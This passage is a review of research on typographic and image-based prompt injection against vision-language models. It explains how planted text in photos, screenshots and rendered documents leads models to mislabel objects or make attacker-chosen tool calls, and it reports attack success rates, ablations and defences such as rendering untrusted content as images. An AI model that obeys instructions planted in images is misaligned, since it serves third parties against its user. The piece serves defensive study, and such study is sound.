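# Why vision-language models obey text in images: the evidence on commanding wording, formatting and official-looking panels

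## What a typographic attack is and what must happen for it to work

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text together and answers in text. It can also answer in actions if someone has connected it to tools, a browser or a robot, and it is then usually called an agent. Chatbots that accept photographs are VLMs, and so are programs that fill in web forms by looking at screenshots. Many of the images these models process contain writing, such as street signs, menus, invoices and buttons. In a typographic attack, somebody puts readable words into the picture, and the model says or does what the words suggest, although its user wanted something else. The words are label text if they only name or describe a thing, and an injected instruction if they tell the model to do something its user never asked for. A person looking at the same picture could usually read the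 words too, and neither kind of attack uses a hidden pixel pattern.

### How words in a picture reach the model

In the textbook account in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a vision-language model has a vision encoder, a language model, and a component that connects them. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. It then compares the patches with one another over many layers, so that each vector comes to describe its patch in the context of the whole image. Researchers call these vectors visual tokens, by analogy with text tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes.

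In Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models, for example, a small network called the merger combines each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token of the size the language model expects (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens (56 patches along each side make 3,136 patches, and the merger divides that by four). Each token therefore covers a square 32 pixels wide, which fits about one letter of a headline or several letters of small print.

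The language model then receives these tokens in the same sequence as the user's typed question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors go into the context like the embedding (the vector form) of any other token. This design doesn't convert the words on a street sign into typed text, so developers have no transcript to inspect or filter. The model has to recover the words from the vectors, which its developers trained it to do. The Qwen team used 30 million in-house samples of text in images, about as many synthetic samples in additional languages, and about 7 million documents.

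A vision encoder mixes information across the page, so information about a written command spreads beyond the place where it appears. The experiments in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) blocked the model's access to the region containing a command. This stopped the model from carrying out the command when it was typed text, but made little difference when it was in an image. For images, only blocking the whole page worked, because other visual tokens from that page had picked up the command. Some recent models have no vision encoder and feed the patches more or less directly into the language model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model from scratch on the same data, and the encoder-free models did worse on visual questions. A gap remained after the researchers matched the models' total size, and it was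 largest on reading text and charts. Two VLMs may therefore react differently to a sign just because one of them reads worse.

### The apple and the iPod

The history of typographic attacks starts with CLIP, a model OpenAI announced in early 2021. CLIP scores how well an image matches each of several captions, but it cannot answer in words. Given one caption per category, it works as a classifier by picking the best match. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read text in images.

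In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which reported units inside CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name. One unit responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers reasoned that if the units react so strongly to writing, handwriting alone might fool the classifier, so they stuck wrong labels on household objects. CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI's accompanying post, *multimodal neurons*, called these "typographic attacks" and said that they need "no more technology than pen and paper".

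To measure a success rate, which the labelled fruit couldn't provide, the team also used a program to paste words onto 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The words were in one font and at the same eight places. The team counted a success when CLIP's top category became the attacker's category, and left out images that CLIP had already put there. "Trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of the pictures as waste containers. The success rate was 62.2% for "shark", which targeted the great white shark category, and 46.5% for "meow", which targeted the Siamese cat. Each word changed around 8% of the pixels. Because the font and placement were fixed and the inked area was nearly equal, the gap between "trash" and "meow" must come mostly from the words and the categories they target.

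None of these words is a command. The result also doesn't establish that CLIP mistook the apple for an iPod, because the classifier had to pick one category and the word "iPod" was in the picture. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP could tell most attacked pictures apart correctly once its options included captions such as an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on it. LLaVA, an early VLM built on the same vision encoder, could to some extent distinguish the depicted animal from the added word. The encoder had therefore kept the information about the real object, and the error arose in how the rest of the system used it.

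### Three outcomes under one name

The term has since broadened considerably. In *QuISE*, a paper on a defence, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) class a range of studies as typographic attacks, including work on misleading labels, images that replace the user's task with another one, and harmful requests turned into pictures. These are different failures, and a feature that makes one more likely does not necessarily make the others more likely.

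In the apple case, a wrong label leads the model to answer an honest question incorrectly, even though the label contains no instruction. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on a large scale with modern models in *SCAM*. They photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stands next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the writing. They then had each model choose between the object and the word. With the writing visible, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points on average across 99 CLIP-type models. In VLMs that answer in text, the drop ranged from under 3 to nearly 59 points.

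Obeying an instruction is a different event, in which the model drops its user's task or adds to it because of an instruction in the picture. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, printed instructions on ordinary objects and placed the objects in view of a vehicle's camera. The attacker here is a third party who doesn't know what the user has asked.

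In other studies, the user is the attacker and sends a forbidden request as a picture, hoping the model won't refuse it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) therefore measures success as the share of harmful requests the model complies with.

Studies of refusals often find that harmful requests get past a model more easily as images than as typed text. Yet Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, find that an injected instruction has less effect as an image than as text. They explain the apparent contradiction by treating refusing harm and following instructions as separate behaviours, both weaker when the words are in an image. On this account, using an image makes it easier to get a forbidden answer but harder to hijack a task. If they are right, evidence about refusals is a poor guide to which cues make a model follow instructions in an image.

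### Counting success, and splitting it in two

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker intended. If the model follows the instructions on a sign in 30 of 200 trials, the ASR is 15%.

Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack, and a single ASR figure doesn't show this. In one of their two tests, Zhang and colleagues record a success if the model calls the tool the attacker named, regardless of the details it fills in, so a payment to an account the attacker didn't specify would still count. Studies of wrong labels often report lost accuracy instead. This is close to an ASR when the model chooses between the object and the attack word, but not when it can answer freely, because some of the errors will be ordinary mistakes unrelated to the text. A model also sometimes gives the attacker's answer when there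 is no attack text in the image, so a careful study measures how often this happens and either subtracts that rate or excludes those cases.

Setting such chance hits aside, the model has to recover the words from the pixels and then act on them:

P(success) = P(read) × P(follow given read)

The second factor is the probability that the model acts on the words once it has read them. Suppose a small grey notice appears in 100 screenshots, and the model reads it in 40 of them and acts on it in half of those. The ASR is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. If larger print means the model reads the notice in 80 screenshots and still acts on it half the time, the ASR doubles to 40%. The ASR also rises to 40% if the print stays small and grey but the notice is reworded as a command, and the model still reads it in only 40 screenshots but acts on it every time. The ASR is the same in both cases, but the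 causes are different and so are the remedies.

One rough way to separate the steps is to show the model the same picture and ask it to write out the text. This probably overstates how much the model reads during other tasks, because a model told to look for words may find some it would have missed while counting chairs. Reading also comes in degrees, since a model may catch the verb and miss the account number. Still, a transcription test sets an upper limit on how much better legibility could explain. If the model already transcribes a notice correctly in 98 trials out of 100, a larger font can hardly improve its reading.

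Almost every cue can affect both steps, reading the text and following it. Large type is easier to read, and in ordinary documents it also signals importance. A numbered list helps reading by putting white space around each line, and it might encourage following because it looks like a set of tasks. The two effects are perhaps hardest for an experimenter to separate in a fake system window, which puts dark letters on a plain background in a clean frame and also suggests that the text comes from the computer itself. Even imperative wording can affect reading, because commands tend to be short, and short lines are easier to recover from a few tokens.

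### Four candidate explanations

One explanation is that models learn to obey typed text and carry the habit over to text in images. Instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to carry out requests, uses mostly typed examples. Since the model processes visual tokens in the same sequence as typed ones, a habit of acting on commands may well apply to both. This explanation predicts that commands work better than plain descriptions of the same content, in images as in text, and that the effect depends on instruction tuning. The extent of the carry-over is contested. Zhang and colleagues found that six VLMs almost always followed a lone benign instruction, whether typed or shown in an image, but preferred the typed one when the two conflicted. This preference was largely absent in base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and it shrank when the researchers trained models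 on harmless instructions written in images. These results fit a habit that training attached mainly to typed text and that applies more weakly to text in images.

Another explanation is that an image doesn't record who wrote the text in it. Typed input comes with tags that separate the developer's text from the user's and from material that a tool has fetched. A screenshot gets one tag for everything in it, including the site's own menu, advertisements and strangers' comments. Ling and colleagues suspect that VLMs may treat any text they perceive as a command without checking where it came from. Tags might not solve the problem even if each piece of text in an image had its own. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied only typed text and found that language models infer the author of a passage largely from its style, even where the tag contradicts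 it. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% where the model's internal confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest. If the same is true of images, text written in the style of a user or developer should succeed more often than the same request in another style, and training models to rank sources should help if it includes images. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) reports that earlier training of this kind was largely text-only, and that the best results often came from mixing text and image examples.

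A third possibility is that models have learned to trust official-looking documents. In a huge collection of scanned forms, manuals and answer keys, text under an official heading is presumably right more often than a scribble in the margin. A model that learned this pattern would rely on such text even when it contains no command. If so, changing only the heading or logo, while keeping the words, their size and their position the same, should change the model's answer. This explanation is harder to distinguish from the problem of unmarked authorship, because an official heading suggests who wrote the text and also gives a reason to believe it. A single experiment can seldom show which of the two affected the answer.

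The simplest explanation is that some cues only make the words easier to read. Cheng and colleagues varied the size, opacity, colour and position of label text and found that more visible text distracted the models more. Their smallest letters were 3 pixels high, and illegibility probably explains the weaker effect at that size. If easier reading fully explains a cue's effect, transcription should improve in step with the attack success rate, the cue should stop mattering once the model reads everything anyway, and a cue such as bold type should help label text as much as it helps a command. Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect to attention, with conspicuous words drawing the model's processing away from the rest of the picture. This explanation is slightly different, because a model could read two notices equally well and still give more weight to the more conspicuous one.

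The four are compatible, and a fake system window could benefit from all of them at once, so it is hard to learn anything from the fact that it works.

### What an ablation can show

An ablation removes or changes one feature and keeps everything else fixed, so any difference in the result must come from that feature. *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) contains an unusually clean example. Three VLMs saw a question with two defensible answers, a student's answer that matched the model's own earlier preference, and a card that gave the opposite answer. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the student's answer and the card. Only the card's heading changed. The models switched to the card's answer in 5.4% of trials when the heading was "alternative answer" and in 24.9% when it was "official answer key". The answer on the card kept the same wording, place and styling, so easier reading can hardly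 account for the difference. Trust in official documents would explain it well, but so would a guess about who wrote the card.

Most attacks are designed to succeed, so their designers have no reason to vary one factor at a time. Ling and colleagues choose wording that models reliably recognise and act on, and place it where it is likely to receive attention. The combination reached success rates of up to 98%, which shows that the attack is dangerous but not how much of its success came from the wording and how much from the placement. Brown and colleagues raise the same problem with comparisons between published VLMs, which differ in data, architecture and computing power all at once.

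Suppose a notice with a logo, a bold heading, numbered steps and a command succeeds in 60 trials out of 100, and a scribbled remark succeeds in 10. The 50-point difference reflects all four features together, so it doesn't show which ones matter. Removing the features one at a time requires five versions of the notice, including the full one, while testing every combination requires sixteen. The smaller test can mislead if either the logo or the heading is enough to produce the full effect, because removing just one then changes nothing and a hasty reader will conclude that neither matters.

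It's also easy to change more than one thing by accident. Lu and colleagues edited the attack text in 600 pictures and compared changes of appearance (blur, low contrast, another font, rotation, shrinking) with changes of meaning. Average accuracy was 57.1% under attack, 64.6% after the changes of appearance and 86.6% after the changes of meaning, against 88.9% on clean pictures. However, four of the five changes of meaning (meaningless characters, corrupted letters, deletion and a blank patch) left little or nothing to read, so the 86.6% average combines the effect of changing the message with the effect of removing it. In a further test, they avoided this problem by using real words unrelated to the question. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points in one model and 6.0 in the other, bringing both close to their results on clean pictures. This is better evidence that the content of the words matters,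 and not just the presence of writing.

Even a perfect ablation only identifies which feature matters. To find out which step the feature affects, the experimenter also needs to test how accurately the model transcribes the text in the same pictures, before and after the change. If adding a bold heading raises the attack success rate from 20% to 40% while transcription accuracy stays at 95%, legibility is probably not the reason. If transcription accuracy rises from 45% to 90%, the heading may only have made the notice readable.

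## The same command given as text and as an image

The most basic ablation for an injected instruction gives the model the same words once as typed text and once as an image of that text. The difference between the two attack success rates is the modality gap. For example, a model that obeys a command in 70 of 100 typed documents and in 20 of 100 page images has a gap of 50 percentage points.

In *Text as Images*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test with harmless questions. They printed each benchmark question under its picture and left the prompt empty. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, the open model LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 35.4 points to 14.6, while OpenAI's GPT-4V fell from 67.7 to 63.5. When asked to copy out the text in 30 images, GPT-4V did so almost perfectly, but LLaVA got only some of the words and missed the meaning. Much of the gap between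 text and image scores in open models of that time probably came from failing to read the text.

Current models read text in images far better than earlier ones. In a transcription test by Zhang and colleagues, ten recent VLMs recovered at least 97% of the words on rendered pages. If such models still obey a command less often when it appears in an image than when it is typed, failure to read the words is unlikely to be the main reason.

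### Two instructions that exclude each other

Zhang and colleagues wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions, and no single reply can satisfy both instructions in a pair. In one pair, the first instruction is to write a sentence about a cat and the second is to write one about a dog. In other pairs, the choice is between capitals and lower case, or between French and German. The researchers typed one instruction and put the other in an image, using the same framing for both and no system prompt. They also swapped which instruction went into the image and which came first, giving four arrangements of each pair. They ran each arrangement five times, for a total of 420 queries to each of six models.

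Every model favoured the typed instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often as the one in the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. The second ratio is imprecise because, in 420 queries, it means Kimi-K2.6 followed the image instruction about once, and doing so one more time would have halved the ratio. The preference for text is much more certain, because the same models followed the image instruction nearly every time when it was the only one, and swapping the instructions between text and image rules out their content as the cause.

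Still, this conflict is mild, because both instructions could have come from the user and neither was related to an attack.

### Turning untrusted text into pictures

The same team tested real injections against a defence called Pictionary. The application converts every outside document or tool result into a plain black-on-white image before passing it to the model, while the system prompt and the user's request remain text. The attacker's words are therefore the same with and without the defence.

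The researchers used two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user asks for a summary of a document and the answers to three factual questions about it, but the document also contains a request for an unrelated tool call. Four documents and fourteen such requests give 56 combinations. AgentDojo tests agents on banking, office, travel and messaging tasks, and the attack is in content that a tool has fetched. The researchers used 130 AgentDojo combinations, in which an attack succeeds only if the agent does exactly what the attacker specified, down to the account number. They tried each request in seven framings, and on AgentDojo they counted a combination as a success for the attacker if any of the seven worked.

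Attack success rates in per cent:

| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 22.3 |
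| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 | 7.1 | 50.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 46.4 | 90.0 | 49.2 |

Giving the command as an image instead of text never raised the rate at which models obeyed it. GPT-5.4 mini's rate on DirectInject fell from 75% with text to zero with images, but Grok 4.3 still made the attacker's tool call in nearly two thirds of the combinations. The small gaps between text and image for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are weak evidence of how they treat images, because their low text rates left little room for a drop.

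The models could read the rendered documents. On DirectInject, their scores on the user's factual questions fell by at most 1.3 points when the document was given as an image. Copying errors matter more on AgentDojo, where one wrong digit in an account number makes an attack fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered only 92.7% of the strings that contained digits, email addresses or links. The researchers therefore rescored the trials, also counting attempts with wrong or missing details as successes. Success rates rose by at most 6.2 points for images and 5.4 for text, so copying errors explain only a small part of the gap.

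A fixed set of attacks may make any defence look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues also pooled attacks from two automated searches and from seven professional testers, who spent 144 hours on the task. Some of these attackers worked directly against the image version. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the share of combinations in which at least one attack succeeded dropped from 97.6% in text to 9.5% in images for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the gap between text and images had been 40 points with seven fixed framings, but it was only 2.2 points with the pooled attacks (100% in text and 97.8% in images).

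The effect also occurs with audio. When the team converted the documents to synthetic speech and gave the recording to two models that accept audio, the success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% in one and from 50.5% to 15.8% in the other.

### Is instruction tuning the cause?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from instruction tuning, where images appear mostly as things to describe. To check this, they compared four open models before and after the tuning stage, again on DirectInject. The rates are in per cent:

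| Model | Base, text | Base, image | Tuned, text | Tuned, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 0.0 | 69.0 | 4.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0 | 2.4 | 57.1 | 4.8 |

After tuning, the gap grew from 2.4 points to 64.2 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.3 to 90.5 in InternVL3.5-1B. Both models fit the explanation well, but InternVL3.5-38B doesn't, because it had a gap of almost 48 points before any tuning. The paper's main text describes the gap as largely absent in base models, but its appendix makes the weaker claim that tuning amplifies the gap, and calls the comparison correlational. There is also a floor effect in Qwen3.5-9B. Its base version hardly ever made the attacker's tool call, whether the command came as text or as an image, so it had little room to show a preference.

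In their other test, the team turned 12,379 harmless instructions into images and trained three open models to respond to them with good answers. The training data contained no attacks. After this training, success against image versions of DirectInject rose by 13 to 19 points in all three models. The researchers had frozen the vision encoder, so it can't have become better at recognizing letters, but the language model may have become better at using the encoder's output.

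This is stronger evidence than the comparison of released models, but the researchers didn't measure text attacks after the training or train a comparison group on the same instructions in typed form. If the extra practice made the models more obedient in general, text attacks may have gained just as much, leaving the gap as wide as before, so we can only infer that it shrank. In *Text as Images*, Li and colleagues measured both channels on ordinary tasks, and their results offer some support. They trained a model of LLaVA's design on typed and printed instructions together, and the 13B version scored 38.9 on MM-Vet with typed questions and 30.5 with printed ones. That gap of 8.4 points is smaller than the 20.8 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the typed score was no lower. Some of the gain must come from better reading, though.

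Training on images can also make a model more resistant to commands in them. For *Seeing Through Conflicts*, researchers at Ohio State University turned each of 7,192 user requests into an image, left the typed system rules unchanged, and rewarded two Qwen3-VL models for following the rules when a request conflicted with them. This improved resistance to instructions in images more than the same training on typed requests did. Further tests traced the gain to the conflicts in the data, since merely adding images to the training didn't produce it. Training can therefore make a model more or less obedient to commands in images, depending on whether it practises following or overruling them.

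### One document, three commands

An average over many attacks may hide large differences between them. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels*, a paper from Beihang University, breaks the gap down by what the command asks for. The researchers planted commands in 191 documents, including research papers and sets of passages that a reader has to combine, and asked six models a question about each one. The models received the document either as text or as page images. The question was always typed, and the system prompt always warned that the document was untrusted.

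There were three kinds of command. One told the model to append a marker after its answer, another to put the marker and the answer together on one line in a set format, and the third to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, first for text and then for images:

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78 → 5.01 | 71.72 → 11.35 | 98.73 → 77.96 |
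| GPT-5-nano | 77.95 → 0.00 | 72.12 → 0.00 | 29.53 → 1.12 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46 → 0.00 | 5.11 → 0.00 | 0.93 → 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97 → 47.27 | 97.85 → 59.79 | 30.57 → 0.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10 → 4.48 | 61.63 → 1.92 | 0.24 → 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87 → 0.61 | 89.26 → 6.69 | 3.60 → 0.00 |

When documents are given as page images, Qwen3-VL-8B rarely follows the append command, but with the replace command it gives up the user's answer more than three times in four. Testing only the append command would therefore make page images look like a near-complete solution. Gemini shows the opposite pattern, carrying out about half of the append and format commands in images and almost none of the replace commands. This is perhaps to be expected of a model that prioritizes the user's request, because it can add a marker and still answer the question, but it can't replace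 the answer and still give it. Qwen's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation, and the study offers no other.

Qwen loses some accuracy on page images, but this doesn't seem to explain its low append rate. It answered the original questions about as well from images as from text, but on new questions that required two pieces of evidence, its score fell from 59.22 with text to 36.71 with images. Benchmarks such as *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which poses the same questions as typed and as rendered text, measure this kind of loss without any attack. The Beihang team controlled for it by looking only at the 46 documents on which Qwen's answers were fully correct from both text and images. On these documents, Qwen carried out 72.39% of the append commands in text and 3.37% in images, almost the same gap as in the full set.

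Repeated attempts narrow the gap in this study too. When the attacker could try up to eight differently worded commands on each document, Qwen's deficit for appending in images shrank from 37.37 points to 3.33. GPT-5-nano's deficit remained clear however many commands the attacker tried.

### Commands that a model can read and doesn't obey

The Beihang researchers tested three models on 90 of the documents to measure whether they could read the planted commands separately from whether they obeyed them. In one task, the model had to copy out the planted passage without obeying it. In another, it had to identify the requested operation and its target. In the third, it answered the user's question as usual, and the researchers checked whether it carried out the command.

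When the append command was in an image, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed the passage in 82 documents (91.11%), identified the request equally often, and executed it in 34 (37.78%). In at least 48 documents, therefore, Gemini copied the command correctly in one trial but didn't carry it out in another. GPT-5-nano transcribed about half of its image append commands and executed none.

The two rates come from separate trials, so dividing 37.78 by 91.11 to get 41% doesn't establish how often Gemini follows a command it has read. Gemini may overlook a passage that nobody has asked it to copy. If it read the command on only half of the pages, P(follow given read) would be about 76%. The experiment shows that Gemini was able to read most of the commands it didn't execute, but not that it actually read them in those trials.

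The transcription score also counts a model as failing to report a command when it obeys the command instead of copying it, although the model has obviously read it. This flaw is clearest in text, where Qwen carried out 89 of the 90 typed replacement commands it was asked to copy out. Gemini's transcription score for append commands was likewise lower in text (51.11%) than in images, but this does not show that Gemini reads images better than typed words.

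Another experiment in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* avoids relying on separate trials. The researchers ran character-recognition software over the pages and gave Qwen the uncorrected transcript as typed text. Across append and format commands, Qwen executed 70.96% from the original text, 41.80% from the transcript and 1.11% from the page image. Recognition errors seem to make the attack less effective, but Qwen still executed commands from the faulty transcript about 38 times as often as from the image.

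Finally, the team kept the pages the same and varied the user's typed message, which either permitted or prohibited the operation in the document without repeating what it was. Gemini's success rate in images was low under the prohibition and reached 100% with permission. It could evidently find and read the command on every page once permitted to act on it, so most of its earlier resistance must have had a cause other than poor reading. Permission also greatly increased Qwen's execution of append and format commands in images. In text, Qwen had carried out nearly all of these commands even when the user prohibited them, which is a worse failure than anything it did with images. With permission, GPT-5-nano came close to the maximum in text but stayed far below it in images. It could transcribe only about half of the pages, so reading and authority may both affect its results.

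### Are images the weaker channel?

The results above suggest that models obey ordinary injected commands less often when the commands appear in images than when they are given as text. Many researchers describe images as the weakly guarded way into a model, since safety training has concentrated on text. Both can be true if refusing and obeying are separate behaviours, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

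The evidence on refusals is mixed. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues found that eight of ten open models refused harmful requests less often when the requests were rendered as images than when they were typed, while the other two refused more often. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, typed requests got past GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 considerably more often than pictures of the same requests did. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the ten open models, refused at nearly the same rate in both forms, but in the Beihang team's tests its obedience to an append command almost disappeared when the command was in an image. A single "image weakness" that governed both behaviours would not produce that combination.

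Belief is a third behaviour, and here images sometimes have the advantage. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what the model already believed, either typed or as an image of the text. They established the belief by asking the question five times without any passage and keeping it only if all five answers agreed. The passages contained no commands. If F is the share of questions on which the model adopted the passage's answer in all three of its replies, their measure is

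G = 100 × (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text)

A positive G means that the image was more persuasive. On one of the two datasets, G was 42.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.29 for GPT-5.4. The first value means that Claude adopted the image's answer two and a half times as often as the typed one. The actual rates can't be worked out from G, since 50% against 20% and 5% against 2% give the same value. Most open models scored close to zero, the older LLaVA models adopted the typed answer more often, and GPT-4o adopted the image's answer more often on one dataset and the typed answer more often on the other. Poor reading can't explain an advantage for images, so at least some models seem to treat a printed page as a more reliable source of facts than typed text.

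When Lee and colleagues gave models one passage as text and a conflicting one as an image, the models often favored whichever came last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favored the image when it came last (G = 73.82) and the text when that came last (G = −68.98). On the same dataset, 8 of the 13 models reversed their preference in this way.

Misleading labels aren't consistently more effective as text or as images either. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested pushing models towards the same wrong answer through the prompt, speech or on-screen words. On one benchmark, WorldSense, the typed prompt was strongest against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, while on-screen words were strongest against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Flash-Lite is also the model that obeyed injected commands in images only about half as often as in text,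 so a model can evidently be easily misled by on-screen words without readily obeying commands in images.

Moving even the user's own question from text into the image can raise or lower a model's accuracy. Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, printed questions about the objects in a photograph on a white strip below it. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.3%. LLaVA-1.5's fell from 84.0% to 55.0%, and it answered yes to almost every question. Adding a blank strip had almost no effect on either model, so the printed words caused the changes, not the altered picture.

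### What changes along with the channel

A matched pair keeps the words the same, but it's hard to change only the channel, partly because the image version also adds an attachment. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models typed requests with and without a blank white image. On harmless questions about sensitive subjects, the blank image raised refusal rates by 23 to 51 percentage points in three of four commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, for example, rose from 12% to 63%. Neutral requests were almost unaffected in three of the four. Models may well treat a planted instruction to move money or look up a password as sensitive, in which case part of the modality gap comes from the presence of an image, whatever it contains. Attaching a blank image to the text version would be an easy way to check this.

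The text and image versions of a command can also differ in position. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) points to an earlier comparison in which the typed version was bundled with task instructions and warnings, so exchanging it for the image also moved the instructions. When the researchers swapped only the positions of the two sources and kept everything else fixed, models changed how much they relied on each.

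DirectInject has a similar problem. Its typed version runs the user's request and the untrusted document together in one message, while the image version supplies the document separately. The image may help partly because it marks where the user's request ends. This can't be the only reason, because on AgentDojo the attack sits inside a separate tool message in both versions and most models still show a gap. The Beihang study also marked the document's boundaries in both channels. But for most models the gap is larger on DirectInject than on AgentDojo, and the missing boundary could be one reason.

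Identical words may also not be an equally good attack in both channels. Several of the seven framings imitate the markers that separate one message from the next, which suits typed text. In a separate search, Zhang and colleagues used a program to optimise short additions to an attack on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Additions optimised for text succeeded in 92.9% of trials as text and 14.3% as images, but additions optimised for images from the start succeeded in 56.1%. The gap between channels is therefore about 79 points when the additions are identical and about 37 when they are optimised for each channel. The larger gap shows how the model responds to the same words in each channel. Somebody deciding whether to rely on page images as a defence needs the smaller one, because an attacker can optimise for images.

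An attack can also fail without the model resisting it. In one test with long tool results, a single tall image often exceeded the size limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's interface, and the service rejected it before the model saw it. Attacks succeeded in 0% of trials, but the model also completed only 14% of its users' tasks, compared with 90% when the content was given as text. Splitting the same content into several pages raised task completion to 99%, and the attack success rate stayed at zero.

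The pages in these experiments are mostly clean black print on white, and each replaces an existing typed text. A sticky note or a road sign has no typed original, so the gap measured on documents may not carry over to photographs. Both versions in a matched pair also contain the same command word for word, so we can't tell by comparing them whether the model acted because of an imperative verb, a mention of the user's question or just the presence of the target phrase.

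## Experiments that change the wording

Researchers can test which part of a command matters by changing the wording of the text in the image. The most drastic change is to remove the command and leave only a name. If the model still goes wrong, the command wasn't necessary to cause the error.

### Labels that command nothing

Westerhoff and colleagues put only a word or short phrase on each sticky note, yet the notes cut one small LLaVA model's accuracy from 98% to 40%. Vision-language models built on larger language models mostly did better. The LLaVA models tested all use the same vision encoder, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) picked the real object in about 58% of the photographs, while the version with 34 billion picked it in 85%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 58% with 4 billion parameters, 52% with 12 billion and 82% with 27 billion. One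 exception is Llama 3.2 Vision, which scored only 71% with 90 billion.

Larger language models also did better on general tests of reading text in images, so they probably read the notes at least as well as the small models did and gave them less weight. This comparison isn't an ablation, because released models differ in more than size. In a preliminary ablation of the vision encoder, the team replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted labels better, kept the language model and training the same, and saw no clear gain.

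Some attacks add an argument to the label. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) printed wrong labels above and below photographs of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food, then asked four models to pick the right category. GPT-4V was right 72.7% of the time without added text and 66.0% with a randomly chosen wrong label. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the label named a similar-looking category, and to 31.8% when GPT-4V itself had written the label and a reason to believe it.

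The last figure reflects two changes, because GPT-4V chose the category as well as the reason. The team therefore compared labels with no reason, with a reason written for a different picture, and with a reason written for the picture shown. The matching reason misled every model the most. For GPT-4V, a reason from another picture worked about as well as none, so the extra text alone didn't make the label more effective. For the three weaker models, even a reason from another picture misled them more often than no reason did.

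An agent can act on a statement too. In *CHAI* (2025), a drone in a simulated city always landed on the safer roof until the researchers put a sign on the hazardous one stating that landing there was safe. The drone then went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs. The sign worked without an order because the drone was already looking for a safe place to land. A statement can have the same effect as a command wherever the user's task makes an action depend on a fact. The experiment doesn't show whether an explicit order on the same sign would have worked better or worse.

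### Larger models and commands

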